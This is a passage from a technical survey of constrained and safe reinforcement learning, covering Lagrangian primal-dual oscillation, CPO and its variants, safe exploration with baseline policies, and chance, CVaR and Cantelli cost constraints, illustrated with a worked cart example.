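| 0.65 | always slow | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.45 | always fast | 10 | +0.8 |

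After the fifth round, λ is back at 1.25 and the cycle repeats. Over the cycle, the average cost is 2 and the average reward is 5.2, both exactly right. But four of the policies incur no cost, and the fifth incurs five times the budget. Anyone who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets one of these two kinds. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 0.6 but does not change the policies, because going over the budget still raises λ four times as much as staying under it lowers λ.

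At λ = 0.6 the Lagrangian is 5.2 for every p, so an agent cannot work out how often to go fast from the optimal multiplier alone. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this must be common. For any fixed multiplier, the problem is an unconstrained MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. If every optimal policy of the constrained problem is random, then at the optimal multiplier some deterministic policy must have the same Lagrangian value as those random policies.

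Their example is an agent that has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, R₁ and R₂, and as much of the rest as possible in R₀, which lies between them. The agent can do this by tossing a coin to choose each move. If it earns 1 per step in R₀ and a fixed bonus per step in each of the other two regions, it either stays in one region forever or spends half its time in R₀, depending on the bonuses. When both bonuses equal 1, all policies are equally good. So a zero duality gap guarantees that solving the dual problem gives the right value, but not that it gives a policy.

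### Mixing and averaging policies

Since the averages over the cycle are right, one remedy is to keep all the policies and draw one at random before each run. Most of the convergence guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to such a mixture. Lu and colleagues object that storing every policy from training takes a lot of memory, and that the constraint holds only on average over the draw. With this mixture, one cart in five would still go fast for its entire run.

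Averaging the occupancy measures avoids both objections. For the cart, the averaged measure gives "fast" a share of one fifth, and normalizing it within each state gives a single policy with p = 0.2. In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) built an algorithm that updates the occupancy measure directly and returns its average. That average could still be slightly over budget after finitely many samples, so they train against a budget tightened by a small margin κ. For the cart, this would reduce the reward by 0.6κ, the multiplier times the margin.

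Their method comes within ε of the best reward, without violating the constraints, using a number of samples that grows roughly as 1/ε². The best earlier method with no violation needed 1/ε⁵. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as many samples, rather than 100,000 times as many. The guarantee covers only the expected cost. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any state and action, and a table with an entry for each state-action pair. Neural policies have no comparable shortcut, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their policies.

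### Controlling the price like a thermostat

Another approach improves only the rule for updating λ. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observed that the usual update is integral control, because λ is a running total of the amounts by which the cost exceeded its limit. Integral control reacts late. λ is at its peak when the cost comes down to the limit, so it keeps pushing the cost well below it.

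Suppose the cart's policy changes gradually, with p rising in proportion to 6 − 10λ and λ rising in proportion to 10p − 2. Then p and λ circle around their correct values, 0.2 and 0.6, without getting closer. Stooke and colleagues show that the damping in such a system comes from the curvature of the reward and the cost, and the cart has no damping because both are linear in p. If λ also depends directly on how far the cost currently exceeds its limit, this adds damping, and p and λ spiral in to the correct values.

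Their full rule is

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Δ is the current excess cost J_C − d, I is the running total of these excesses (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the constants K_P, K_I and K_D. The proportional term K_P Δ damps the oscillation. The derivative term K_D ∂ raises the multiplier while the cost is climbing, even if the cost is below the limit d. The integral term is still necessary because, once the excess cost is zero, it is the only term that can hold the multiplier above zero.

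With the usual update, Stooke and colleagues saw λ oscillate or overshoot and recover slowly in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. Adding the proportional term removed most of this behavior. Increasing K_I alone also stopped the oscillation, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. All the constants depend on the units of the reward. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the right λ is ten times larger, and the constants must be too. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient.

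PID control has limits. It relies on a policy that changes gradually; under exact dual descent on the cart, any λ other than 0.6 still makes p either 0 or 1. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points out that the integral term can also grow very fast if the budget is tight and the initial policy is unsafe. It replaces the running total with a weighted average that gives older overspends progressively less weight. But this average falls to zero if the overspend stays at zero for long enough, so λ can then stay positive only if the overspend persists. Researchers are still trying other control rules for λ, including one from 2026 listed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

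### Regularising the problem

The tie at λ = 0.6 disappears if the agent receives a small bonus for acting randomly. The usual bonus is τ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of randomness that is zero for a deterministic policy and highest when all actions are equally likely. With this bonus at every step, the cart's best policy is

p = 1/(1 + exp((λ − 0.6)/τ)).

Now p falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as the multiplier λ rises, and p = 0.2 only at λ = 0.6 + 1.39τ. With τ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, dual descent starting from λ = 0.45 moves to 1.07, then 0.88, then 0.74, where it stays. The last policy is then the right one, a property called last-iterate convergence.

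With a smaller τ, the bonus distorts the original problem less, but p changes more abruptly around 0.6. The cart converges only if the step size is below 1.25τ, so with τ = 0.01, a step size of 0.1 would bring the oscillation back. Accurate answers therefore require many small steps.

In an October 2026 paper, Lu and colleagues add a second regulariser, a penalty on λ² that makes old errors in λ fade. They prove that one policy update per update of λ is then enough. Starting from a good policy, their method needs on the order of 1/ε^3.5 policy updates to come within ε of the best reward and of satisfying the constraint, so halving the error takes about eleven times as many updates. Solving step 2 almost exactly for each value of λ reduces this to the order of 1/ε². Unlike most earlier last-iterate results, theirs does not assume that the agent has a chance of starting in every state.

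The proofs cover the tabular case and a simple kind of parametrised policy, but not deep networks. The small experiments use a choice between two actions, much like the cart's, and two grid worlds with 21 and 25 states. In the two-action problem, the standard primal-dual method kept oscillating, while the paper's method converged to the optimal policy.

### Making the price part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the switching. They train one policy π(a | s, λ) that takes the multiplier λ as an additional input, so that it can respond optimally to any value of λ. After deployment, the agent keeps updating λ from the costs it incurs and acts on the current value. Within a single run, a cart trained this way would go slowly while λ is above 0.6 and fast when it drops below.

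The multiplier records how far the agent has gone over or under the limit so far. Their theorem concerns long-run averages and requires bounded rewards, unbiased cost estimates and the existence of a policy strictly within the constraints. Under these conditions, every run meets the constraints in the long run with probability 1, and the average reward falls short of the best by an amount proportional to the step size. This is stronger than a guarantee for a mixture, which averages over runs, and it addresses Haviv's objection that the limit should apply to each run.

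However, the result covers only long-run averages, not short stretches of time, so it is of little use for a machine that must stay within an hourly budget. In the main test, the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions. All 100 runs met these requirements, but each run lasted 200,000 steps.

### When the transition model is uncertain

So far the transition probabilities have been fixed, even if unknown. In a robust constrained Markov decision process, they can take any values within a given set, for instance because a robot's joints wear out. The agent maximises its worst-case reward while keeping its worst-case cost within budget.

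The zero-gap proof fails here. The worst model varies with the policy, so the set of occupancy measures is no longer convex, according to *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025). Fixing λ also helps less than before, because the worst model for the reward may not be the worst for the cost, and the two no longer combine into a single reward r − λC.

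*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap. An agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at home. It can stay there or try to leave, and an attempt succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step away it always returns. The discount factor is 0.5, and the constraint sets a minimum for the expected discounted number of steps away.

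Ma and colleagues report a duality gap of 21/22 when the worst-case total must be at least 1, but no policy can meet that constraint because the worst-case total is at most 2/9. Their formulas do give a gap for an achievable minimum of 1/9, where the best policy earns 1.700 and the dual problem gives 1.727.

The example also shows where the proof fails. An agent that tosses a coin before each run, and then either always or never tries to leave, meets the minimum of 1/9 and earns 1.727 in the worst case. In an ordinary constrained problem, some stationary policy would do equally well, but here none does. The worst case for the constraint is that attempts rarely succeed, so a stationary policy must try to leave at least 47 per cent of the time it is at home to meet the minimum. The worst case for the reward is that attempts often succeed, so the policy can try at most 42 per cent of the time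 if it is to earn 1.727.

Ma and colleagues therefore use no multiplier. In each round, their algorithm estimates the policy's worst-case reward and worst-case constraint values. If a constraint is violated by more than a tolerance, the next update improves that constraint and ignores the reward. If the constraints hold but the reward is below that of the best acceptable policy so far, the update improves the reward. Otherwise, the algorithm stores the policy and uses its reward as the new standard. In a grid world and a simulated car on a hill, the algorithm kept the agent safe under model errors that could make the non-robust version violate its constraints.

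After T rounds, the shortfall in reward is of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the width of the set of possible models. The allowed constraint violation also includes a term of order c, so if the set of models is wide, the policy may exceed its limit even after unlimited training. The first version of the paper omitted c, and Ma and colleagues corrected the proof after a discussion on OpenReview. A method by Kitamura and colleagues from the same year avoids this leftover error but needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds. It also relies on a binary search, which *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) describes as unreliable when worst-case value estimates are noisy.

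## Keeping within the budget during training

The primal-dual loop is designed to produce a policy within budget by the end of training, but a robot that learns while operating also runs every intermediate policy, and these may far exceed the budget. An algorithm can control their cost by limiting how much the policy changes in each update. This works with large neural networks, but the guarantees are weak. Alternatively, the agent can track its uncertainty and assume the worst about the cost. This gives much stronger guarantees, but they mostly cover small problems and require a safe initial policy.

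### Estimating the cost of an untried policy

In 2017 Achiam and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which they presented as the first policy search method that works for neural networks and comes close to satisfying the constraints at every update. CPO addresses the problem of estimating the expected cost of a candidate policy π′ before running it, using only data from the current policy π.

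An exact formula for this cost exists:

J_C(π′) = J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C(s, a)].

A_C(s, a) is the cost advantage, the extra cost the agent expects from taking action a in state s and then following π, compared with following π from s onwards. E is the average over the states π′ visits and the actions it takes there. The agent has no data on which states π′ visits, so CPO averages over the states π visits instead. This gives the surrogate cost, and CPO builds the surrogate objective for the reward the same way.

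The surrogate is accurate for small changes of policy but can be badly wrong for large ones. Suppose a robot turns right with probability q at each of two junctions. It reaches the second junction only if it turned right at the first, and turning right at the second costs 1. Ignoring discounting, its expected cost is q², which is 0.01 for the current policy, q = 0.1. For a candidate policy with q = 0.5, the true cost is 0.25, but the surrogate gives only 0.09 because it uses the current policy's probability of reaching the second junction. For a candidate with q = 0.145, the true cost is 0.021 and the surrogate gives 0.019.

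CPO therefore restricts the candidates to a trust region. It measures the change of policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they move apart. The average divergence between the action probabilities of π′ and π, over the states that π visits, must be at most δ. For the robot at the junctions, δ = 0.01 allows q to rise from 0.1 to about 0.145. The full update is to

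maximise E[A(s, a)]
subject to J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C(s, a)] ≤ d
and average KL divergence ≤ δ,

where A is the reward advantage, the states come from π and the actions from π′.

### The update step by step

A network with thousands of parameters makes this problem too hard to solve exactly. For small δ, the surrogate reward and cost are nearly linear in the parameters and the divergence is nearly quadratic, and the simplified problem has a quick solution. One update then goes as follows:

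1. Run the current policy and estimate its cost and the gradients of the surrogates from the data.
2. If some step inside the trust region brings the estimated cost within budget, find the one with the highest estimated reward.
3. If there is no such step, take a recovery step, which ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as the trust region allows.
4. Shorten the step until the surrogate cost, recalculated from the data without the linear approximation, satisfies the constraint. This is the line search.

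Step 2 also uses a Lagrange multiplier, but CPO recalculates it at each update from the current gradients and the current distance to the budget. The primal-dual loop adjusts its previous multiplier only slightly, so it reacts late when the policy suddenly becomes more dangerous.

### What the worst-case bound allows

If each update solves the trust-region problem exactly, Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost of the new policy is at most

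d + √(2δ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign:

ε = max over s of |E[A_C(s, a)]|, with a chosen by π′.

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the allowed excess over the budget is about 140. But if each step has a cost of at most 1, no policy's total discounted cost can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound doesn't rule out any policy. Reducing the allowed excess to 1 with the same ε would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller.

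The bound becomes so loose where the derivation adds up the differences between the policies over time. A divergence of δ means that the action probabilities in a state differ by at most √(2δ) in total, on average, which is 0.14 here. These differences build up by a factor of at most γ/(1 − γ) = 99, so the derivation allows the shares of time in each state to differ by 14 in total. But two sets of shares that each add up to 1 can differ by at most 2. Using 2 instead of 14 reduces the allowed excess to 20, which is still a lot for a budget of 5 or 10.

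The agent also cannot calculate ε in advance, because ε depends on the policy that the update will produce. If the new policy acts almost like the old one in every state, ε is small. But the trust region limits only the average change, so the policy may still change a great deal in a state that the agent has rarely visited.

Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably stays within budget if the first policy does. In this update, both the reward and the cost include a penalty for changing the policy. When γ is near 1, the penalty is so large that learning would be very slow. They chose a trust region instead to allow larger steps, and the evidence that CPO is safe in practice comes from experiments.

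### CPO on simulated robots

Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid with a 102-dimensional state. In the Circle task, the agent earned reward for running fast around a large circle and incurred a cost of 1 for every step outside a narrow strip through its middle. In the Gather task, which the humanoid did not attempt, the agent earned reward for collecting apples and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb it touched. The budgets in Circle were 5 for the point mass and 10 for the others. In Gather they were 0.1 for the point mass and 0.2 for the ant, so the point mass could touch a bomb in roughly one run out of ten.

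All experiments used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, which make the worst-case bound even looser than in the example above. In practice, CPO brought the average cost almost directly to the limit in all five combinations of body and task, and in the two with the point mass, the cost followed the limit almost exactly. Each average covers five or ten training runs, so when it is at the limit, some of those runs are probably above it.

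The comparison method was a primal-dual algorithm with the same trust region. It usually ended within budget but often overshot or overcorrected during training. In Ant-Circle it was roughly within budget until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Each iteration took 100,000 steps, or 200 runs of 500 steps, so a physical robot would have been in danger for hundreds of runs before the algorithm corrected itself. With a starting multiplier of 1,000, the point mass stayed within budget but could earn much less reward.

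Fixed penalties did worse. In Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost led to very high costs, and the ant never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

In every task except Point-Gather, Achiam and colleagues trained CPO with a safety margin added to the cost. The margin was the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, as predicted by a small network trained alongside the policy. The curves for these tasks show the cost with the margin included. In a separate test, the margin almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, and without it CPO was still close to satisfying the true constraint.

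Safety also depended on a setting in the estimator of the cost advantages. For the larger bodies, a poor choice made the algorithm overestimate the cost gradient and take unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues found a good value by trying several, but on a real robot each trial would have been a training run with its own risks.

### Correcting the step by projection

A later variant, *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020), handles reward and cost separately. It first takes the best step for reward inside the trust region, ignoring the budget. If the estimated cost of the resulting policy is too high, it then moves to the nearest policy whose estimated cost is within budget. This avoids the line search and gives the algorithm a way to recover from a policy that is already over budget. The projection step printed in the paper omits the factor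 1/(1 − γ) in front of the expected cost advantage. The proof needs this factor, as in CPO.

For a policy within budget, the worst-case cost is the same as for CPO and equally uninformative. If the current policy exceeds the budget by b, δ in the formula becomes δ + αb², where α is large if the cost responds only weakly to changes in the policy. The guarantee for the next policy therefore weakens as b grows. The experiments were more encouraging. In two robot tasks from the CPO paper and two traffic-management tasks with fairness constraints, Yang and colleagues report on average more than 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15 per cent more reward than the methods they compared.

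*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses projection to make every update improve both reward and safety. It replaces the expected total cost with a learned measure of future risk. In its simplest form, this measure is the discounted cost of a single failure, γᴺ for a first failure at step N.

Let g be the direction in which the reward rises fastest and h the direction in which the risk falls fastest. If g and h conflict, the algorithm removes from each the part that points against the other. Each remainder is perpendicular to the other original direction, so a weighted sum of the two remainders makes progress along both g and h.

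With exact gradients and a small enough fixed step, Hao and colleagues prove that every conflicting update raises the reward and lowers the risk, and that the risk falls to a prescribed level within a bounded number of updates. Until then, the policy may be unsafe. If g and h point in exactly opposite directions, as they always do for the cart from the earlier sections, whose policy has the single parameter p, the method removes both entirely. In an emergency-braking problem with known dynamics, the policy Hao and colleagues trained was safe from every state they tested and came within 1.05 per cent of the optimum on average.

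### A barrier in front of the budget

The updates so far let the policy move right up to the limit, where a small error in the estimated cost takes it over. A logarithmic barrier keeps some distance. The agent maximises

J(π) + η log(d − J_C(π))

with a small η > 0. As the cost approaches the budget, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so it never pays to use the budget up completely.

For the cart, with reward 4 + 6p, cost 10p and budget 2, the barrier objective is highest when the unused budget is 5η/3. With η = 0.1, the cart goes fast with probability 0.183 instead of 0.2, leaves 0.167 of its budget unused and earns 5.1 instead of 5.2. The barrier acts like a penalty on cost whose weight is η divided by the unused budget. Here the weight is 0.1/0.167 = 0.6, the same as the optimal Lagrange multiplier. Unlike a multiplier that is raised only after the policy exceeds the budget,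 this weight rises while the policy is still within it.

A long step could still jump over the barrier, and the agent has only noisy estimates of its cost, so it has to use an upper confidence bound on the cost and take shorter steps as it gets closer to the limit. It also has to start within budget, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined.

### Why safe episodes must not cancel unsafe ones

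Theorists compare exploration methods by adding up the lost reward and the budget overruns over all of training. They usually study a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, unknown transition probabilities and K episodes of H steps each. The agent chooses a policy π_k before episode k and runs it once. J and J_C are now undiscounted totals over the H steps, and π* is the best policy within budget.

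Regret is the reward the agent gives up by not using π* from the start. In its weak form, regret and cumulative violation are plain sums over the episodes:

Σ (J(π*) − J(π_k)) and Σ (J_C(π_k) − d).

The strong form counts only the episodes in which the agent does worse than π* or exceeds the budget:

Σ max(0, J(π*) − J(π_k)) and Σ max(0, J_C(π_k) − d).

The weak form can miss large violations, as the cart under dual descent shows. The cart repeats a cycle of four slow policies and one fast one. Its average cost and reward over the cycle are exactly right, so the weak violation and the weak regret are both zero. But after 1,000 rounds it has run 200 fast policies, each 8 over the budget, so its strong violation is 1,600.

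Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, object that driving too cautiously in one episode does not make up for crashing into a wall in the one before. The weak measure is reasonable if the budget is for a shared resource, such as the total energy used in training, but only the strong measure makes sense for crashes.

Earlier proofs for primal-dual algorithms covered only weak regret, and in 2020 Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta asked whether any such algorithm could also do well on strong regret. Müller and colleagues were the first to show that an efficient one can. Their algorithm adds an entropy bonus and a penalty on the multiplier to damp the oscillations, and explores using optimistic estimates of reward and cost. With high probability, its strong regret and strong violation both grow no faster than K^0.93, up to constants and logarithmic factors.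 The average violation per episode therefore tends to zero, and so does the share of episodes that exceed the budget by more than any fixed amount.

But it does so very slowly. The exact exponent is 13/14, so halving the guaranteed average violation takes 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times as many episodes. Methods that solve a linear program before each episode achieve √K, so they need only four times as many, but they are harder to scale.

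The algorithm did better in simulation than its bound suggests, although its settings were chosen by experiment rather than taken from the theorem. On random problems with five states, five actions and five steps, in which reward and safety conflicted, the standard primal-dual method kept exceeding the budget. Changing its learning rate changed the speed of its oscillations but not their size. The regularised version settled on a safe policy.

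### Paying for exploration with unused budget

Even when the violation grows slowly, some episodes exceed the budget. Müller and colleagues point out that an agent without prior knowledge cannot avoid this, because it has to try an action at least once to learn that the action is unsafe.

The agent can explore within the budget if it starts from a safe policy that leaves part of the budget unused. Suppose the designer knows that going slowly has zero cost and that no action costs more than 1 per step, but not what going fast costs. The agent can still go fast with probability 0.2, because even at a cost of 1 per step, the expected total cost would not exceed the budget of 2. It can adjust the probability as it learns the true cost. If the only known safe policy used the whole budget, the agent could not try anything that might cost more.

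*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into an algorithm for CMDPs with many states. It requires a baseline policy whose expected cost d_b is known and below the budget d. At first, the agent runs only this policy. It counts how often each action leads to each next state and estimates the probabilities, rewards and costs, with error bars that shrink as the counts grow.

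After that, it chooses a new policy before each episode by solving a linear program that combines optimism and pessimism:

- It adds a penalty to the cost of every action, larger for actions it has rarely tried.
- It adds a bonus to the reward of those same actions.
- Among all transition probabilities within the error bars, it picks the ones that look best for the policy.

The penalty keeps the agent safe because it is large enough to cover the errors in the estimated cost, including the error from using the most favourable transition probabilities. On its own, it would also discourage the agent from trying anything new. If the penalty makes a policy appear to exceed the budget by x, the agent has to use the baseline policy for about a fraction x/(d − d_b) of the time. Since each step earns at most 1, this reduces the reward by at most H times that fraction. The bonus is therefore roughly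 the penalty multiplied by H/(d − d_b), which is enough to make up for the loss.

Bura and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses during training is within budget. In the table, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and the rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Needs a safe baseline | Strong regret | Strong violation |
|---|---|---|---|
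| OptCMDP | no | S√(AH⁴K) | S√(AH⁴K) |
| Regularised primal-dual | no | K^0.93 | K^0.93 |
| OptPess-LP | yes | H³√(S³AK)/(d − d_b) | 0 |
| DOPE | yes | H³S√(AK)/(d − d_b) | 0 |

OptCMDP, a linear-programming method from Efroni and colleagues, does not use pessimistic cost estimates. OptPess-LP has the penalty and the bonus, but uses only the estimated transition probabilities. In simulations by Bura and colleagues, OptPess-LP was so conservative that it kept returning to the baseline policy for long stretches.

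The zeros in the table mean that the expected cost stays within the budget, though the cost of a single episode can still exceed it. The zero violation reported by Bai and colleagues is different because it applies to the policy their algorithm returns, not to the policies it tries while learning.

DOPE's opening phase can be long, of the order of S²AH⁴/(d − d_b)² episodes. Halving d − d_b, the budget the baseline leaves unused, makes the phase four times as long. Bura and colleagues tested the algorithm on a toy problem with three states and six steps per episode, and on a media player with a buffer of up to 20 packets that had to limit its use of a fast connection. In both, the baseline used a fifth of the budget. Without constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 4,000 episodes for the toy problem and about 550,000 for the player.

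DOPE stayed within budget in both tests and lost less reward than OptPess-LP, while OptCMDP exceeded the budget substantially. A less cautious baseline reduced DOPE's regret only slightly.

A safe policy for the opening phase does not make the rest of training safe. The algorithm in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also begins with a strictly feasible policy. This phase adds no violation and at most H per episode to the regret. But the algorithm then explores with optimistic cost estimates, and its strong violation can grow.

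### Testing a policy on many possible worlds

Counting visits is impossible when the states are continuous, as they are for most robots. A common substitute is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point. To be safe, a policy must stay within budget under the worst dynamics consistent with the model's uncertainty, and finding those dynamics is generally intractable.

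In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead draw a finite number of possible dynamics from the model and require the policy to stay within a slightly tighter budget under all of them. With enough samples, at least one is very close to the true dynamics, and the tighter budget covers the remaining difference. As data come in, the algorithm trims each sample to fit the new error bars, which makes the constraints less restrictive.

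The algorithm must also be made to explore. According to Vignola and colleagues, ActSafe, a 2025 method, spends its first episodes purely on exploration, and a 2026 method by Wendl and colleagues adds a reward bonus for uncertainty, which can be hard to tune. Vignola and colleagues instead require each policy to encounter enough uncertainty over a run. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already does this, the requirement has no effect. Training ends when no safe policy can meet the requirement, because there is then little left to learn about any of them.

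They prove that, with high probability, every policy during training stays within budget and the final one is nearly optimal. The guarantee needs at least one starting policy that is safe, with some margin, under all the dynamics that seem possible before training. The final policy is nearly optimal only among policies that the agent can reach from the starting policies by gradual changes without exceeding a tightened budget on the way. A better policy may exist that the agent can never reach safely.

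The number of samples in the theorem is another obstacle. For a state with n coordinates and an allowed failure probability p, it must be at least

log p / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ))).

B limits how far the true dynamics may be from the initial model, and φ grows as the closest sample has to match the true dynamics more accurately. With n = 4, B = 3 and p = 0.01, this gives about 300 million samples even if φ were zero. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large but report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

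In simulation, their algorithm learned to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, in five training runs each, without exceeding the budget in any episode. When they applied the constraint only to the model's average prediction, the algorithm violated it on both tasks. On the pendulum, the algorithm also found a good policy faster than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

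They then tested a version with an ensemble of neural networks, which the theorem does not cover, on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. After training on recorded drives, the car continued to learn on the track and earned more reward while staying within budget in all three runs. A version that used only the average of the networks' cost estimates had higher costs.

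In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) rely even more heavily on a safe starting policy than the work that used recorded drives, because they want the agent never to enter an unsafe state during training. All the agent's experience comes from a randomised starting policy, based on a hand-written controller or safe recordings, that they assume stays in safe states. For discrete actions, the learned policy shifts probability towards actions with higher expected reward, but gives none to actions that the starting policy never takes. It can therefore produce only sequences of states that the starting policy could also have produced.

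This argument holds only if the assumption about the original policy does. For continuous actions, Lim and colleagues add random noise to the controller's output, which can produce an unsafe action. They concede that a policy fitted to safe recordings is not strictly safe when it runs, and that in practice their method allows a small probability of visiting unsafe states.

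## What a limit on average cost leaves out

A budget on expected cost limits an average over many episodes. Without discounting, a robot's policy A might have a total cost of 25 in every episode, while policy B has a cost of zero in 97.5 per cent of episodes and 1,000 in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 25, so a budget of 25 allows both, and B is the better solution to the constrained problem if it has a slightly higher expected reward. But the worst 5 per cent of episodes have a mean cost of 25 under A and 500 under B, because half of those episodes under B are disasters with a cost of 1,000.

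Policies like B can even be optimal in a constrained problem. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) points out that an optimal policy may combine rare catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time, because the cautious episodes leave budget for the catastrophic ones.

Several other constraints depend on more of the cost distribution than its mean. They usually reduce the reward, and some need more data or a larger state. Below, G is the total cost of one episode, so J_C is the mean of G.

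### One budget for all starting states

The expected cost also averages over the states in which episodes start. Suppose the robot is equally likely to start in any of ten positions, and its policy incurs a cost of 10 from nine of them and 160 from the tenth. The average is 25, which is within budget, but every episode from the tenth position incurs more than six times the budget. If half of all episodes start there once the robot is in use, the expected cost rises to 85.

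According to *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), limiting a percentile of the cost instead of the mean does not solve this problem, because the percentile is also calculated over all starting states together. The paper's method separately limits the expected cost from each starting state, except those from which no policy could meet the limit.

Each starting state then needs its own Lagrange multiplier, and with continuous states there are infinitely many. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for autonomous driving, therefore trains a second neural network that outputs a multiplier λ(s) for any state s. The policy can no longer offset a dangerous start with nine harmless ones. But the limit for each start still applies to an average, so B would pass if it behaved the same way from every start.

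### Limiting the chance of exceeding the budget

A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode goes over budget:

Pr(G > d) ≤ δ.

In finance, the value at risk is the smallest amount that a loss exceeds with probability at most δ, so this constraint keeps the value at risk of G at or below d.

Algorithms for expected costs can handle a chance constraint the same way they handle Geibel and Wysotzki's limit on the probability of failure. The agent tracks its total cost so far and incurs a separate, single cost of 1 when that total first exceeds d. The expected value of this new cost is the probability of exceeding d, so δ becomes its budget. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) derived the Lagrangian gradient that a primal-dual algorithm needs for such constraints.

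Checking a limit δ on the probability of a violation takes many episodes. With δ = 0.02, a batch of 500 episodes from a policy exactly at the limit contains about ten violations, and the estimated probability has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, almost a third of the limit. Halving δ doubles the number of episodes needed for the same relative accuracy.

A chance constraint also doesn't account for how far an episode goes over budget. With d = 25 and δ = 0.05, policy B satisfies the constraint and would still satisfy it if each disaster cost a million, but a policy that costs 26 in every episode violates it.

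### Limiting the mean of the worst cases

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost of the worst share δ of episodes, which for δ = 0.05 is 25 under A and 500 under B. Computing it seems to require finding the worst episodes first, but a formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev avoids this:

CVaR = minimum over η of η + E[max(0, G − η)]/δ.

For B, the expression equals 500 + η/2 when η is between 0 and 1,000, so its minimum is 500, at η = 0. For a fixed η, the expression is an expected value, and an algorithm can adjust η along with the policy and the Lagrange multiplier. A policy whose CVaR is at most d also satisfies the chance constraint with the same d and δ.

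Estimates of CVaR are noisy because only the worst few episodes in a batch contribute. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, avoid sampling the tail by assuming G is Gaussian. For δ = 0.05, its CVaR is then J_C + 2.06σ, where σ is the standard deviation of G. They derive an upper bound on this quantity for use in a trust-region method like CPO. In tests with simulated robots and a wheeled Jackal robot, they report that their method satisfied the constraints every time and performed 1.93 times as well as the methods they compared it with.

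The Gaussian assumption is least accurate in the cases where a tail constraint matters most. Under policy B, σ is 156, so the Gaussian formula gives a CVaR of 347, while the true value is 500.

### A bound from the mean and the variance

Cantelli's inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For any x > 0,

Pr(G ≥ J_C + x) ≤ σ²/(σ² + x²).

Setting x = d − J_C and requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ gives the constraint

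J_C + σ√(1/δ − 1) ≤ d.

For δ = 0.02 the square root in the Cantelli constraint is 7, so the mean cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. For a Gaussian cost, about two would be enough. No tighter bound that uses only the mean and the variance holds for all distributions. Every policy that satisfies the Cantelli constraint also satisfies the CVaR constraint, and therefore the chance constraint.

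*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) introduces Canary, a version of CPO built around this bound. CPO needs a quantity that can be written as a sum of per-step costs. The variance can't be written that way, but the square of the total cost can. If the total so far is y and the next step has cost C, the square grows by C² + 2yC. For example, three steps with a cost of 1 each add 1, 3 and 5, which sum to 9, the square of 3. Canary therefore includes y in the agent's state and treats C² + 2yC as a second cost. When no step inside the trust region satisfies both the Cantelli constraint and the limit on the mean, Canary first brings the mean below d and then tries to satisfy the Cantelli constraint.

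In the main experiment, the probability of exceeding the limit had to stay at or below 2 per cent. A four-legged robot had to run on a limited supply of energy, a point robot had to reach targets among hazards, and an agent had to cross a small frozen lake while avoiding icy squares. Each method had 30 training runs per task. The table shows the share of runs that met the 2 per cent requirement on average over the second half of training, with the mean reward in brackets.

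| Task | Canary | CPO with a CVaR constraint | CPO with a chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 100% (81) | 0% (123) | 0% (203) |
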